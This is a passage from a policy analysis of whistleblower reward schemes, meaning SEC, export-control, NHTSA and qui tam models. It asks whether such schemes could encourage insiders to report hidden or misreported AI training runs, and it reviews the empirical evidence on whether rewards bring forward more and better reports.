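An insider at an AI developer can already use the SEC programme if the company has misled investors. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the false statement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must also have made it knowingly or recklessly, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, which include shares in private companies. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping start-up Nate, alleging that he had raised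 more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contractors actually made by hand.

A developer that gives investors a false training total, or falsely assures them that it has filed every report the law requires, could break the same rule. A false figure given only to the Commerce Department in a confidential filing is unlikely to be securities fraud, because investors never see it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that says nothing about a hidden run may therefore be safe, unless it has claimed never to have crossed 10^26 FLOP.

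Materiality is likely to be the hardest part to prove. The 58-day run's chip cost of nearly $140 million is 28% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only about 0.35% for one that takes in $40 billion. At the larger company, the SEC would probably have to argue that investors cared about the legal consequences, for example because regulators might delay the release of an important model.

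A stock-market listing gives insiders more grounds for a report to the SEC. A company must publish a registration statement before it sells shares to the public, and it can be liable to investors for leaving out a material fact that the law required it to include. It then files quarterly and annual reports, which its chief executive and finance chief must certify. A misleading blog post about a model can also affect its share price. Alphabet and Meta have had these duties for years, and any private developer that lists its shares takes them on. Its employees also gain protection from retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But listing does not create a duty to publish the size of every training run, so an insider would still have to connect the run to something material to investors.

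The SEC has shown interest in false claims about AI, and National Law Review expects it to bring more cases over companies' AI disclosures. In March 2024, it penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for exaggerating their use of AI, but they paid a combined $400,000, far below the threshold for a whistleblower award. The SEC also rarely acts against large companies at present. According to Cornerstone Research findings cited in Legal 500's review, fewer than 7% of the SEC's 235 stand-alone actions in fiscal year 2026, or 16 at most, were against public companies or their subsidiaries.

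### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The bill closest to a whistleblower award for AI deals with chip smuggling. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which passed on 20 May 2026, would require the Commerce Department to set up an award programme for export-control violations within 120 days of becoming law. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) describes the programme as modelled on the SEC's, but the two differ in important ways.

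The bill offers the same share as the SEC programme, between 10% and 30% of the fine collected. It has no $1 million threshold, so a tip that led to a fine of $200,000 could earn up to $60,000. But the Secretary of Commerce "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC must pay a whistleblower who meets its conditions. One clause of the bill describes the programme as rewarding information that leads to fines or forfeiture of property, but the clauses on payment mention only fines. Someone whose tip let officials seize a warehouse of smuggled chips might therefore receive nothing if no fine followed.

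A new Export Compliance Accountability Fund would pay the awards, using fines from cases that depended on whistleblowers. It could also pay for reviewing tips and, once the department had paid all outstanding awards, for other enforcement work. At the end of each year, money not needed for expenses or expected awards would go to the Treasury, so the fund could not build up a large reserve like the SEC's. Warner's office notes that the bill provides no new money.

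The bill would make anonymous reporting easier. An insider could report anonymously with or without a lawyer, although the department could require a name before paying. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. The 90-day interval is in the text that the Senate passed, although Warner's office gives it as 30 days.

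The bill excludes compliance and audit staff from awards in much the same way as the SEC. They qualify only after a 120-day wait, unless the case involves obstruction or conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". That wording suits investor fraud better than export controls. An auditor who found that chips were going to a foreign military laboratory might be able to prove serious danger but no financial harm, and would then have to wait. The bill does not reduce awards for people who took part in the violation.

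Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could sue directly in federal court, usually within six years of the retaliation, for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. The protected acts include reporting a violation to an employer. But the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary of Commerce, which could recreate the problem in *Digital Realty*. An employee at a chip distributor who was fired after warning only a supervisor might have no claim. Congress could prevent this by protecting "an individual" instead of "a whistleblower" in the retaliation clause.

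The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version, H.R. 6322, with amendments by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it since. Other chip bills have a faster route to passage. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three of them to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The award bill was not among them, so like Grassley's bill it may lapse when the current Congress ends.

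### Which statute contains the reporting duty

The bill would reward tips about violations of the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that sets up export controls, and of any regulation, order or licence issued under it. It would therefore cover violations of a training-run reporting duty only if Congress put the duty in that part of the Act or the Commerce Department imposed it under that part.

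| Source of the duty | Could a tip about a breach earn an award? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule under the Defense Production Act, as proposed in 2024 | No | The rule would belong to a different statute |
| FRONTIER Act | No, unless Congress adds a cross-reference | Its duties would be separate from export controls |
| SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act | No | These are state laws |
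| New reporting duty in the export-control part of the 2018 Act | Yes | A breach would violate "this part" |
| Export licence for chips that requires the buyer to report large runs | Probably | The bill covers breaches of licences |

BIS wrote the 2024 proposal and also enforces export controls, so the same officials could receive tips about a company's smuggled chips and its hidden training run, but be able to pay only for the tip about chips. Congress could fix this with a sentence extending the programme to any AI reporting rule that BIS enforces.

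If the duty moved into export-control law, a licence condition would cover data centres abroad that buy American chips, but not a run in Texas on chips that never left the country. The fines might also be too small to fund a useful award. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that each handled transactions worth more than $100 million. A $100 million sale could bring a fine of $200 million and an award of up to 30% of that, or $60 million. But a false statement about a training run may involve no transaction, which would limit the fine to about $375,000 and the award to about $112,000. Fines under the Defense Production Act would be lower still, since the maximum stated in the Commerce Department's mandatory surveys under that Act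 is $10,000, which would limit the award to $3,000.

### How large a penalty an award needs

SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could not exceed an SEC-style threshold. Without the threshold, the whistleblower would receive at most $300,000. If the Attorney General proved two violations, such as a missing framework and a missing transparency report, the penalty could reach $2 million and the award $600,000. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a whistleblower who reported a smaller one would receive nothing.

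These sums are low compared with what an insider risks. A person who cares only about the average financial result would come out even if:

award needed = chance of loss × size of loss ÷ chance of a penalty

penalty needed = award needed ÷ whistleblower's share

Suppose an insider has a 50% chance of losing $2 million in pay and equity, and a 30% chance that the report leads the government to collect a penalty. The average loss is $1 million, so the award has to be about $3.3 million for the insider to break even on average. If the award is 30% of the penalty, the penalty has to be about $11 million. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would need to prove at least 12 violations and collect close to the maximum for each.

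If the government proved only one, the maximum award of $300,000 would be worth $90,000 on average to the insider. That would offset a 4.5% chance of losing $2 million, so it might persuade someone who was already very hard to identify.

Other assumptions change the result considerably. Each row below changes one thing about the original case.

| Change | Award needed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
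| None | $3.3 million | $11.1 million |
| The agency pays 10% instead of 30% | $3.3 million | $33.3 million |
| Payment takes five years, and the insider discounts it by 5% a year | $4.3 million | $14.2 million |
| Two insiders with the same risk share the award | $3.3 million each | $22.2 million |
| Retaliation remedies replace half of any loss | $1.7 million | $5.6 million |
| Anonymity reduces the chance of loss to 10% | $0.67 million | $2.2 million |

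Anonymity makes the largest difference and costs the government little. Better retaliation remedies also help, so a legislature that strengthened both would need much smaller awards. But insiders would probably want more than the break-even amount, because most people would not accept an even chance of losing $2 million on a gamble that only breaks even on average. Some people would report for no money, and for them an award is useful mainly because it makes the risk affordable.

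Larger penalties would raise awards without changing the award rules. The proposed FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day for late transparency reports could exceed $11 million in 12 days. Its penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to register would take about three years to reach that amount. In the European Union, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An award of 30% of a €15 million fine would be €4.5 million, enough for the insider in the example, but the AI Act offers no awards.

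Daily penalties can reward insiders for waiting to report. Under the FRONTIER Act's transparency rule, each day's delay could increase a 30% award by as much as $300,000. The SEC discourages this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, but it would be hard to prove that an engineer waited a week to make more money rather than to find a lawyer. Congress could avoid the problem by basing the award only on penalties accrued by the day the insider learned of the violation, plus a short period for getting legal advice.

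### The vehicle-safety programme

The closest precedent for rewarding tips about safety reports is in the car industry. The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pay employees and contractors of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers for original information. According to Covington's *NHTSA publishes whistleblower program final rule* (2024), awards range from 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected in a case worth more than $1 million, and former staff are also eligible. An AI law modelled on this Act could cover contractors and cloud providers as well as a developer's employees.

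NHTSA's whistleblower programme covers safety defects, breaches of vehicle standards and failures to notify or report to the agency, but only if they are likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. That condition would not work well for AI, because officials need training-run reports to decide whether a model deserves attention. An insider should therefore not have to prove the danger before claiming an award for exposing a missing report.

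According to TAF Coalition's *Life Is a Highway*, NHTSA had made only one award by the time the paper was written. It gave $24 million to Gwang-Ho Kim, an engineer who told the agency about safety problems at Hyundai and Kia. Kim approached NHTSA in 2016, and Hyundai dismissed him later that year. In 2020 the companies settled allegations that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and given the agency inaccurate information about the recalls. Kim received his award in November 2021, about five years after he came forward.

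The settlements totalled $210 million, but the companies paid only $81 million in cash. They agreed to spend some of the rest on safety improvements, and NHTSA deferred the remainder as long as they complied. Kim's $24 million was about 30% of the cash and less than 12% of the total. Mayer Brown (2024) notes that NHTSA's final rule excludes performance obligations, restitution and amounts held in abeyance. This could hurt AI whistleblowers, because a regulator might prefer that a developer hire auditors or build a safer computing system rather than pay cash. If a developer settled for $5 million and could spend $4 million of it on its own safety work, only $1 million would count, and an SEC-style threshold would rule out any award.

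Penalties in the car case were high enough for a large award because the law counts each vehicle as a separate violation. The maximum for one violation is only in the tens of thousands of dollars, far less than SB 53 allows, but the total for a related series of violations can exceed $100 million. A reporting law for AI would naturally have nothing like 1.6 million cars to count, but a legislature could count each day of delay or each false figure separately, or set the maximum as a share of the run's cost. A penalty of 10% on the $140 million run would come to $14 million, enough for an award of $4.2 million.

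NHTSA also missed its deadline for writing the programme's rules by about seven and a half years. Congress gave it 18 months, until the middle of 2017, but Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA promulgates final rule on whistleblower program* (2025) records that the agency proposed its rules in April 2023 and adopted them in December 2024. The agency could pay awards before then, as it did to Kim, but an insider deciding whether to risk a career would have had little idea how it chose the amount. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act sets a deadline of 120 days for its programme, which would help only if the Commerce Department met it.

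### Awards that do not depend on the penalty

A legislature could keep penalties modest and make awards depend less on them. The table applies four designs to the original insider, who faces an average loss of $1 million and reports one SB 53 violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The assumed chance is 30% that the government collects a penalty and 60% that it confirms the violation. The second figure is higher because a regulator may confirm a violation but accept a correction instead of a penalty.

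| Design | Payment if the condition is met | Average value to the insider |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of penalties above an SEC-style threshold | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30% of any penalty | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| 30% of any penalty, with a minimum award of $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.05 million |
| Fixed payment of $2 million once the agency confirms the violation | $2 million | $1.2 million |

A minimum award keeps the familiar percentage for large cases and protects whistleblowers in small ones. But if the award depends on the government collecting a penalty, insiders still risk getting nothing when the regulator settles for a promise to do better. The minimum award can also exceed the penalty, so a manager and an employee at a small company might arrange a violation, pay a $1 million penalty and share a $3.5 million award. Reputational damage and the threat of prosecution make this unlikely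 at a large developer, and a rule against paying anyone who planned the violation would deal with the obvious cases.

Fixed sums give insiders the most certainty. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offers money for information on terrorism and certain other national-security threats without tying the amount to a fine. An AI regulator could publish a scale, such as $250,000 for a late document, $1 million for a false compute total and $3 million for a hidden run. It could also pay more for tips that arrive before a run ends, while officials can still examine the model before the company uses it. The main risk is setting the wrong amounts. A sum large enough for a senior researcher with $2 million at stake may be far more than necessary for a cloud account manager who risks much less, and a generous payment for a minor filing mistake would attract tips that waste the agency's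 time.

Paying whistleblowers once the agency confirms a violation also gives the agency more power over the outcome. It could save money by declining to confirm a violation, or by calling a hidden training run an innocent misunderstanding. A whistleblower would need a right to appeal to someone outside the agency, and a deadline for the decision.

Minimum awards and fixed sums both need a source of money other than the penalty. One source is a yearly fee on frontier developers. An agency that expected to pay two $3.5 million awards and spend $3 million on staff each year would need $10 million a year. If 15 companies shared the fee, the Commerce Department's highest estimate in 2024, each would pay about $670,000. If five shared it, each would pay $2 million, or about 1.4% of the chip cost of one 58-day run. Congress could collect the fee through the registration system that the FRONTIER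 Act proposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

Honest developers would reasonably object that they were paying for other companies' violations, although they would also benefit if the scheme stopped rivals from hiding runs. The agency could refund unused money or deduct it from the next year's fee, and still use violators' penalties to replenish the fund. Unlike the chip bill's fund, a fee-financed one would have money for the first whistleblower before the government had won its first case.

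## Do rewards produce more and better reports?

A reward fund is worth its cost only if awards change what people do. The case for them depends on four claims:

- money persuades some people to report who would otherwise have kept quiet;
- the extra reports are good enough to use;
- agencies act on them;
- companies that expect all this break the rules less often.

Economists have tested these claims mainly on fraud against American investors and the federal government. Nobody appears to have tested them on AI developers.

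### Whether money brings people forward

In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, told Parliament that they had found no empirical evidence that American rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. They had visited the SEC and other agencies in autumn 2013, when the SEC's programme was about two years old and had paid only a handful of people, so it could offer little evidence. The False Claims Act, which rewards people who sue companies for defrauding the federal government, had a longer record, having operated in its modern form since 1986, but the regulators gave it only one paragraph.

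Tip counts can't establish whether rewards produce more and better reports. The law firm Ashurst, summarising research by Lockhart, notes that the SEC received 18,354 tips in fiscal year 2023, a record and almost 50% more than in previous years. But whistleblowing cases at the Financial Conduct Authority, which offered no rewards, rose by 55% in 2012 and another 42% in 2013. Publicity or a run of scandals could explain either increase.

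Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found a better test. They studied 5,138 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. In that period, three regional appeals courts issued decisions that made the suits more lucrative. A 1994 decision weakened the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined, a 2002 decision let whistleblowers recover more than their first complaint had alleged, and a 2007 decision allowed penalties far above the damage done. Each decision bound only the trial courts in its own region, so Dey and colleagues could compare those courts with the rest of the country.

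Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more suits. The average court had fewer than three a year, so that is roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. The effect is small, but the rulings only improved an existing reward. Offering $2 million where the law now offers nothing would be a much larger change, so the 6.9% figure is a poor guide to its effect.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested rewards in a laboratory experiment where participants could report law-breaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Rewards significantly increased reporting and did little to displace the other motive in the experiment, the wish for social approval. This somewhat eases the worry that payment "crowds out" conscience, though the participants were not risking their careers.

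A field experiment had a less encouraging result. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He randomly varied whether reporting an absence earned money and whether the report seemed likely to have consequences. The table shows the share of employees who reported a colleague.

| What Fiorin told employees | No payment | Payment |
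|---|---|---|
| Examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face | 15% | 10% |
| A guarantee that the government would not receive the reports | 6% | 12% |

Paying employees for reports doubled reporting when the reports could not hurt anyone, but reduced it by a third when they could. Fiorin concludes that the employees shared the government's goal of reducing absence but disliked being paid to harm their peers.

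An engineer who reports a false compute total is accusing a company, and the company would pay the penalty, so the aversion should be weaker. It may not disappear, because the person who prepared the filing might sit at the next desk and most of the team probably owns shares. An agency could help by explaining who would bear the penalty and by letting whistleblowers decline the award or give it to charity.

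Awards also compensate whistleblowers for what they lose. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers and estimated that their annual income fell by up to 8.6%, or $6,500, compared with similar colleagues. Against this they set an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying three averages:

18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000

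The comparison is probably too favourable. Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood as a stand-in for pay, so someone who lost a job but didn't move might show no loss. A few huge settlements also raise the average, and successful whistleblowers waited about four years for their money. Neither figure is very informative for a researcher with $2 million of equity at stake.

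### Whether the extra reports are any good

Dey and colleagues found that in courts affected by larger rewards, the Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percentage points. This is evidence against the British regulators' fear that rewards would attract opportunists with rumours or public information, because the department should have dismissed such cases faster.

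Some of that improvement may not come from better evidence. After the 1994 ruling, a defendant could offer a whistleblower more money in return for a wide release from liability, which might produce settlements in weak cases. The department also had a new reason to join suits, because joining let it stop such deals. Dey and colleagues checked cases that the department had brought without a whistleblower and found significantly smaller effects. That makes a general change in enforcement an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out these new incentives to settle and to join suits.

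The longer record is also mixed. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) uses data on 5,967 completed whistleblower suits. Only 35.7% of the healthcare cases recovered any money. The number of healthcare suits that ended in a settlement levelled off at about 75 a year in the mid-1990s, while the number dismissed kept growing. Some of the dismissed claims may have been true but too expensive to pursue, and some defendants no doubt settled weak claims to be rid of them.

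Defenders of rewards say deliberate abuse is rare. *Revisiting Old Arguments Against Whistleblower Awards as UK Reconsiders Their Implementation* (2024), an Oxford Law Blogs post by whistleblower lawyers, reports only five documented cases of the SEC disqualifying someone for abusing its programme. But this figure covers only people the SEC punished, not how many tips were wrong or trivial.

The economic model in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* suggests that rewards have to be larger where retaliation is severe. To keep false reports down, larger rewards call for tougher sanctions on people who lie, and courts must be accurate enough to tell false accusations from true ones. An AI regulator would have an advantage here, because it could check many tips against a developer's records within days.

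The British regulators also warned that a court might distrust a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. This matters most when the case depends on the whistleblower's word, and less when the whistleblower has only told investigators which invoices to request. The regulators were also concerned about entrapment, in which someone lures others into an offence in order to report it. The person drafting a developer's filing, for example, could enter half the true token count and then report the false figure. The rule suggested earlier, against paying anyone who planned the violation, should remove most of the temptation.

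### Waiting, and going around the company

A more realistic problem is that awards may lead people to delay reporting. Scheetz and Wall ran an experiment with office workers and managers in which the fraud was either above or below the SEC's threshold for an award. Knowing about the awards appeared to make participants more inclined to wait. In later interviews, people were confused about whether the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions determined the award, even with the rule in front of them. Someone who believes that a bigger fraud brings a bigger award has a reason to let the fraud grow before reporting it.

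These were stated intentions, and the SEC has reduced relatively few awards for unreasonable delay. But a delay that does little harm in an accounting case could be long enough for a 58-day training run to finish. The fixed payments described earlier would be easier to understand, and paying more for early tips would give insiders a reason to report quickly.

The evidence is also against critics' prediction that rewards will send employees straight to the government, bypassing managers who could have corrected a mistake. When appeals courts made whistleblower suits more lucrative, the share of whistleblowers who had first complained internally did not fall noticeably. Dey and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a drop of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large shift is unlikely.

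Estimates of how many whistleblowers report internally first vary widely. The figure is about 80% in the SEC's programme, according to Oxford Law Blogs. Of the 1,666 employees in the court documents that Dey and colleagues studied, 897 (54%) had clearly done so. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of that study, found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance.

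The 897 employees said their companies ignored about 60% of the complaints and investigated only 6%. These figures make internal channels look worse than they are, because complaints that a company resolves seldom become lawsuits. But they suggest that many of the people who went to the government had first given their company a chance to fix the problem.

### Whether agencies act on them

An agency can act on a tip without imposing a penalty. The British regulators wrote that fewer than 1% of their whistleblowing cases led to a fine, because most led to closer supervision. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major economic crime in Britain, took some action on over 92% of the disclosures it received through its online portal in 2024–25, according to Kingsley Napley (2025). For a training run, closer supervision or a corrected report may be what the agency wants. The American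 schemes pay nothing for such results, as the British regulators complained.

They also called those schemes complex and costly to run. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower suits in 2018, when those suits recovered $2.1 billion. An AI programme would be unlikely to pay for itself this way, because the government usually has no money to recover when a training run is misreported.

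Speed is a greater concern than cost. The average Justice Department investigation in Dey and colleagues' data lasted 409 days, and a 36.5% increase would add about 149 days, long enough to complete two of the 58-day training runs in the earlier example. Longer investigations may well mean better cases, but an AI regulator would need to do a quick first check and leave any dispute over penalties until later.

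Tips are less likely to overload an agency that has at most 15 developers to watch. In the earlier base-rate example, 100 large runs produced about five tips, two of them correct. If awards doubled both correct and mistaken tips, the agency would receive about ten and learn of four of the five misreported runs. A small office can manage ten tips a year, as long as a few people don't flood it with submissions, as two did at the SEC. Limiting awards to people with direct knowledge of a run would help prevent that.

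Promoting whistleblowing could also lead an agency to investigate less on its own. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* (Nan, Tang and Ye, 2025) shows how this can happen in a model of company auditing, even though a tip makes the enforcer investigate harder and so gives auditors a reason to do better work. An AI agency would need to keep checking reports even when nobody had complained.

### Whether companies comply more

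Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* points out that the number of awards cannot show whether companies commit less fraud. More cases might mean that whistleblowers are catching a larger share of frauds, or that there are more frauds to catch.

*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares two groups of American companies. The SEC programme covered every listed company from 2011, but whistleblowers could already earn rewards for exposing accounting fraud at some of them. These were companies whose shares were owned by the pension fund of a state with its own broad False Claims Act. The SEC programme should have changed less for them than for the others.

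Berger and Lee measured the likelihood of fraud with the F-score, which uses a company's published accounts to estimate the chance that someone has manipulated them. That likelihood fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the rest. State laws reduced it by about 11.5%, and audit fees did not measurably change.

A lower F-score might mean that managers got better at making accounts look normal. The Dodd-Frank Act also introduced rewards and protection from retaliation together, so the fall can't be attributed to rewards alone. The state results help separate the two effects, because Berger and Lee found stronger deterrence where the law gave whistleblowers larger financial incentives. Their study did not assess what the programmes cost companies.

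Leder-Luis estimated how much public money whistleblower suits saved by deterring fraud against Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. He studied four groups of successful suits and tracked spending on the treatments that whistleblowers had identified as fraudulent. He estimated what that spending would have been without the suits by combining data on other treatments whose costs had been rising in a similar way. The suits produced settlements of $1.9 billion and reduced later spending by an estimated $18.9 billion over five years, after allowing for patients who switched to other treatments.

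The cases Leder-Luis studied were among the largest successful ones and accounted for about 7% of all healthcare settlements. The ratio of savings to settlements varied widely among them, so it would be a mistake to apply a ratio from these cases to an ordinary one. He also did not compare the existing law with one that had no rewards, so he shows that exposing a fraud can change an industry's behaviour, but not that offering a reward does.

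### Britain's change of course

The economists Spagnolo and Nyreröd replied to the British note of 2014 in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*. They argued that "even important institutional players" had made claims that lacked empirical backing or openly conflicted with independent research. In a separate survey, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, they described the evidence on information, deterrence and administrative costs as "rather encouraging". Spagnolo helped to produce some of that evidence, including the laboratory experiment, but the studies by Dey and colleagues, Berger and Lee, and Leder-Luis also support that assessment.

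British policy has since moved slowly towards rewards. In May 2024 the Labour politician David Lammy promised a reward scheme, but it appeared in neither the party's manifesto nor the new government's first legislative programme, according to Mondaq's *Rewarding whistleblowers will only be effective as part of a wider package*. The SFO's director, Nick Ephgrave, has argued strongly for an American-style programme. Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) reports that the government was exploring financial incentives as part of its December 2025 Anti-Corruption Strategy. Even the head of the Financial Conduct Authority now says he is "not in principle opposed" to them, according to Linklaters' *A price on information*.

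Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has gone furthest in offering rewards. Its Strengthened Reward Scheme offers between 15% and 30% of the tax collected when a person's information brings in at least £1.5 million, so the smallest award at the standard rate would be £225,000. The scheme started on 6 April 2026, according to Investment International's *HMRC homes in on tax evaders with launch of reward scheme* (2026). It excludes taxpayers who took part in the evasion and civil servants who learned of it at work. Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* (2026) warns of opportunistic reports and strain on staff, much as the regulators did in 2014, but it is too early to know whether either has happened.

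HMRC bases its awards on unpaid tax, excluding penalties and interest. A developer that hides a training run usually owes the government only a penalty, so copying this scheme for AI would pay whistleblowers nothing.

### What carries over to training runs

Leder-Luis's model explains why fraud laws suit rewards so well. A whistleblower and a lawyer will sue when:

chance of winning × their share × amount recovered > their costs

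The amount recovered depends on the damage already done, while much of the public benefit comes from preventing future damage. He notes that a small but continuing fraud may therefore be worth stopping even though nobody would profit from suing over it. A misreported training run is an extreme case, because it may not have caused any loss yet, and correcting the report lets officials examine the model before it causes harm. A reward set as a percentage of past losses would give insiders almost no reason to report, which supports the fixed payments and minimum awards described earlier.

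The size of the effects is harder to apply to AI. If developers misreport 5 runs in 100, a 17% fall in misreporting, the midpoint of Berger and Lee's range, would prevent fewer than one. The AI industry could respond more strongly, since each company would know that its staff were among the few people the programme was meant to reach. But researchers would probably never be able to measure the result, because there are so few developers and no equivalent of Medicare claims or published accounts to compare. Lawmakers would have to judge the programme by individual cases.

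Berger and Lee suggest that rewards lead managers who are not involved in fraud to tighten internal controls, because they don't know what a colleague might report. This should work well for AI. Tighter controls could catch later training that was left out of a developer's report, which can happen when separate teams never add up their totals. An honest manager who feared a report by a whistleblower would have good reason to make the teams add them up.

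Insiders may be less willing to speak because a misreported training run has no obvious victim. Butler and colleagues found that the prospect of public judgment discouraged whistleblowing when the public knew little about the harm and encouraged it when the public knew more. Few people know why a wrong FLOP figure would matter, so an engineer who exposed one might look disloyal over a technicality. A regulator could change that fairly easily by explaining what it uses the reports for.

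### What developers would let their staff see

Large awards might lead developers to tell their own staff less. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix it or report it. With moderate rewards, the manager shares the information. When rewards are too large, workers prefer reporting to fixing, so managers stop telling them, and both reports and repairs decline. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) finds that stronger incentives reduce misconduct but can make a firm less efficient because the manager distorts what employees hear.

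Both results come from theory. Zheng illustrates the danger with Theranos, the blood-testing company that kept employees from learning how badly its devices worked. The case shows what secrecy can do, but not that rewards cause secrecy.

The earlier example, in which 30 insiders gave about a 45% chance of a report, shows roughly how much secrecy would cancel the benefit of an award. Suppose an award doubles each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 4%.

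| Insiders who know enough to report | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 30, as before | 71% |
| 15 | 46% |
| 8 | 28% |

A developer would cancel the gain from the award by halving the number of people who knew, and cutting that number to eight would leave the regulator worse off than with no award.

Developers can't easily hide a training run from the people who operate and pay for it. They can much more easily hide what they told the government, unless the regulator publishes the reported figures or lets staff check them in confidence.

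Restricting what safety staff can see would do more damage. If managers stopped circulating the results of dangerous-capability tests, the safety team could no longer judge whether a model was fit to release, and that judgment is worth more to the public than an accurate compute total. Managers have some reason not to go this far, because SB 53 requires large developers to produce risk assessments, and a team can't write a sound one without the facts. But a company that already limits access to protect its trade secrets could tighten the limits without attracting much notice.

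Stronger protection from retaliation could have the same effect, since managers in these models respond to the likelihood of a report rather than to the money. The better answer is to limit what earns an award. If the government pays for evidence of a missing or false filing, rather than for any test result that alarms an employee, a manager gains little by keeping test results from the safety team. Lawmakers could also require each developer to give named safety staff the full compute records and test results for every large run, make withholding them a violation, and offer an award for reporting it.

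## Private suits on the government's behalf

An agency that offers awards can still ignore a sound tip about a hidden training run, in which case the insider gets nothing and the record stays wrong. In a qui tam suit, a private person (the relator) sues for money that the violator owes the government, and the relator can usually continue the case if officials decline to join.

| | Who brings the case | What the private person can gain | If the agency won't act |
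|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower award | The agency | A share of what the agency collects | No case and no award |
| Retaliation claim | The whistleblower, over their own treatment | Their job, back pay and damages | They can usually go to court, but the false report may stand |
| Citizen suit | Someone whom the violation harms | A court order and legal fees; penalties normally go to the Treasury | They can sue |
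| Qui tam suit | The relator, over the government's loss | A share of what the government recovers | The relator can proceed unless the government gets the case dismissed |

Citizen suits are common in environmental law. Under the Clean Water Act, a person who uses a polluted river can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice. Such suits would work poorly for training-run reporting, because a person suing in federal court must show a personal injury, and hardly anyone could trace an injury to a wrong FLOP figure.

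### From a sealed complaint to a share of the money

The main American qui tam law is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to deal with contractors who cheated the Union army. The Act applies to people who knowingly make false claims for federal money or knowingly avoid paying money they owe the government.

A relator first files a complaint with a court under seal and gives the Justice Department "substantially all material evidence" (OpenJurist's *31 USC 3730*). The defendant doesn't receive a copy yet, so an engineer could keep working at the company while officials investigate. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges can extend it for good cause. They routinely do, so the average investigation in the earlier study lasted 409 days.

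The department then decides whether to join the case, which lawyers call intervening. If it joins, it takes primary responsibility for the suit. If it declines, the relator may continue alone. Once the department has decided, the court normally unseals the complaint, and the employer learns who filed it. An anonymous tip to the SEC is less likely to reveal the whistleblower's identity.

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty of about $14,300 to $28,600 for each false claim, as of the 2025 inflation adjustment. The court can reduce the multiple to two if the defendant promptly gives investigators everything it knows, according to the text published by GovInfo. The relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government joined the suit and 25% to 30% if it did not, plus legal costs, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh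 the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025).

Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* separate the settlements and judgments by whether the government took part.

| | Government joined or otherwise pursued the case | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments, fiscal year 2024 | $2.32 billion | $0.31 billion |
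| Settlements and judgments, fiscal year 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Relators' shares, fiscal year 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |
| Settlements and judgments since October 1986 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |

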